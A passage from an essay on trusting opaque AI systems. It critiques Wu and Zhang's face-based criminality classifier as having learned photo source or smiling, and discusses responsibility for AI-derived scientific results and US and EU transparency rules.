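Wu and Zhang, in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, give the network's accuracy as 89.51 per cent, not the 95 per cent that Durán reports. Even an accuracy of 95 per cent would mean little for a man it had flagged, because few people are criminals. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, calculated his chance of being one with Bayes' theorem:

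P(criminal | flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) ÷ (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044

Here 0.89 is the share of criminals the network flags, 0.07 is the share of other men it flags, and 0.0036 is Wu and Zhang's figure for the crime rate in China. Among 100,000 men, the network would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the others, so a flagged man would have a 4.4 per cent chance of being a criminal. Wu and Zhang used this result to show that their critics had exaggerated the danger, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of the method.

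Even this calculation assumes that the network recognised something about criminals. The two sets of photos came from different places, like the X-rays in the COVID-19 studies. The police had published or supplied the 730 pictures of criminals, and Wu and Zhang had collected the 1,126 pictures of other men from the internet. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that the network could therefore have learned to tell the sources apart.

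Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels, but that test couldn't show whether their network had learned to recognise criminals or the source of the pictures. After shuffling, both groups contained pictures from both sources, so the network would have failed equally badly in either case.

Bowyer and colleagues showed how easily such a result can arise. They took 1,721 police mugshots and the same number of faces from a public collection of photographs, and trained a simple program on 60 per cent of the pictures. It classified 95.86 per cent of the rest correctly. When they tried it on 689 faces from a third collection, which probably included few or no convicted criminals, it labelled 63 per cent of them criminal.

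Wu and Zhang had some information about what the output depended on, but they did not notice the problem. Using a separate method, they identified three measurements that differed between the groups. On average, the criminals' upper lips were 23.4 per cent more curved, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 19.6 per cent smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6 per cent closer together. Wu and Zhang took these for differences in facial structure.

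*Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the Calling Bullshit course on misleading claims, offers a simpler explanation. When people smile, the corners of the mouth spread and the upper lip straightens. The men on the internet had probably posed for flattering pictures, whereas the men in the police photos had less reason to smile. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling, and that they and their students saw the men in the internet photos only as more relaxed. But how relaxed people look would also be a poor guide to who commits crimes.

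Suppose that 90 per cent of the men in the internet photos had a faint smile and only 10 per cent of those in the police photos did. A program that labelled every unsmiling man a criminal would be right about 90 per cent of the pictures, close to what Wu and Zhang reported. If a border agency used it on 1,000 innocent travellers whose passport photos were as solemn as the police photos, it would flag 900 of them. An officer who knew that the program relied on smiles could predict this, while one who knew only its accuracy would expect it to flag about 100.

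Calling Bullshit stresses that critics didn't need the details of the algorithm, because the sources of the photos already showed that the comparison was unfair. This supports Durán, who wants people to judge a system by how its makers collected their data and by whether the system fits with other knowledge. As a simple check of the same kind, Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any such paper if pictures with different labels come entirely from different sources.

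Yet the argument about smiling started from the three measurements. These describe the photos and don't prove what the network used, but they gave the critics a specific, testable idea of what had gone wrong. Bowyer and colleagues also suggest that if people could have asked the algorithm how it reached its conclusions, the answers would have made no sense and might have led its makers to see the flaw. Durán partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a defender of explanations could use them to argue that the network had ignored scientifically important features.

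Wu and Zhang had the measurements and still drew the wrong conclusion. Someone had to connect the measurements with what everyone knows about smiling to find the likely fault. The measurements helped reveal that fault even though they gave nobody a reason to believe the outputs. Evidence against a belief can take away its justification, as Goldman's reply to the Norman case allows, and knowing what an output depends on is one of the main ways to get such evidence.

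### Who answers for an opaque instrument?

So far, trusting advice has meant believing it, but many philosophers use "trust" in a stronger sense. Durán and Pozzi describe it as reliance plus an extra factor, such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. If a car won't start, its owner may be disappointed, but it would be strange for her to feel betrayed. A patient can feel betrayed by a doctor who ignored his interests. On this view, even perfect reliability would justify only relying on a program, not trusting it.

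The difference matters in science, where researchers use results they can't check themselves. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023), the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that this has been acceptable because scientists trust colleagues who can answer for their part of the work. A biologist may not understand her co-author's statistics, but her co-author does and will have to explain any mistake. If part of the work comes from an AI system that is opaque to everyone, no scientist can answer for that part, and the system can't take responsibility itself.

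Uwe Peters, another philosopher, replies that scientists can do much of this work with models that aren't opaque. He also thinks people can take responsibility for a tool without fully understanding it, and that denying this would give developers an excuse when their products fail.

Peters seems right about responsibility in the sense of accepting blame, since a laboratory can promise to withdraw a faulty result whatever tool it used. But Koskinen's point is partly about who can explain why a result should stand when someone challenges it. According to computational reliabilism, the laboratory can answer by describing its tests, its data and the debates about its method. That will satisfy a critic who doubts the program in general, but not one who asks whether this particular result depended on a quirk in the data, unless the laboratory can vary the data and find out.

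### What American and European law require

A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device rules. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces these rules, kept this condition when it revised its guidance in January 2026.

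A maker can still sell an opaque program in the United States, but normally has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. (Software that analyses medical images, such as mammograms, can't use the exemption however clearly it shows the basis for its output.) The law therefore lets makers give doctors a basis they can review instead of giving the FDA some of the evidence of reliability it would otherwise demand. This makes sense if doctors do review the basis, but the experiments with apartment prices and biased diagnoses suggest that they will often miss mistakes they could have caught.

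The European Union asks for both transparency and reliability. Article 13 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must also state how accurate it is and describe foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

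The bank with the fishing-town branch would benefit from such instructions if the developer had thought of variable incomes. But Article 13 doesn't specify how well users must be able to predict a system's outputs, or over what range of cases. A developer could supply a clear-sounding explanation and a true accuracy figure, and the loan officer might still not know that the program counts only last year's income.
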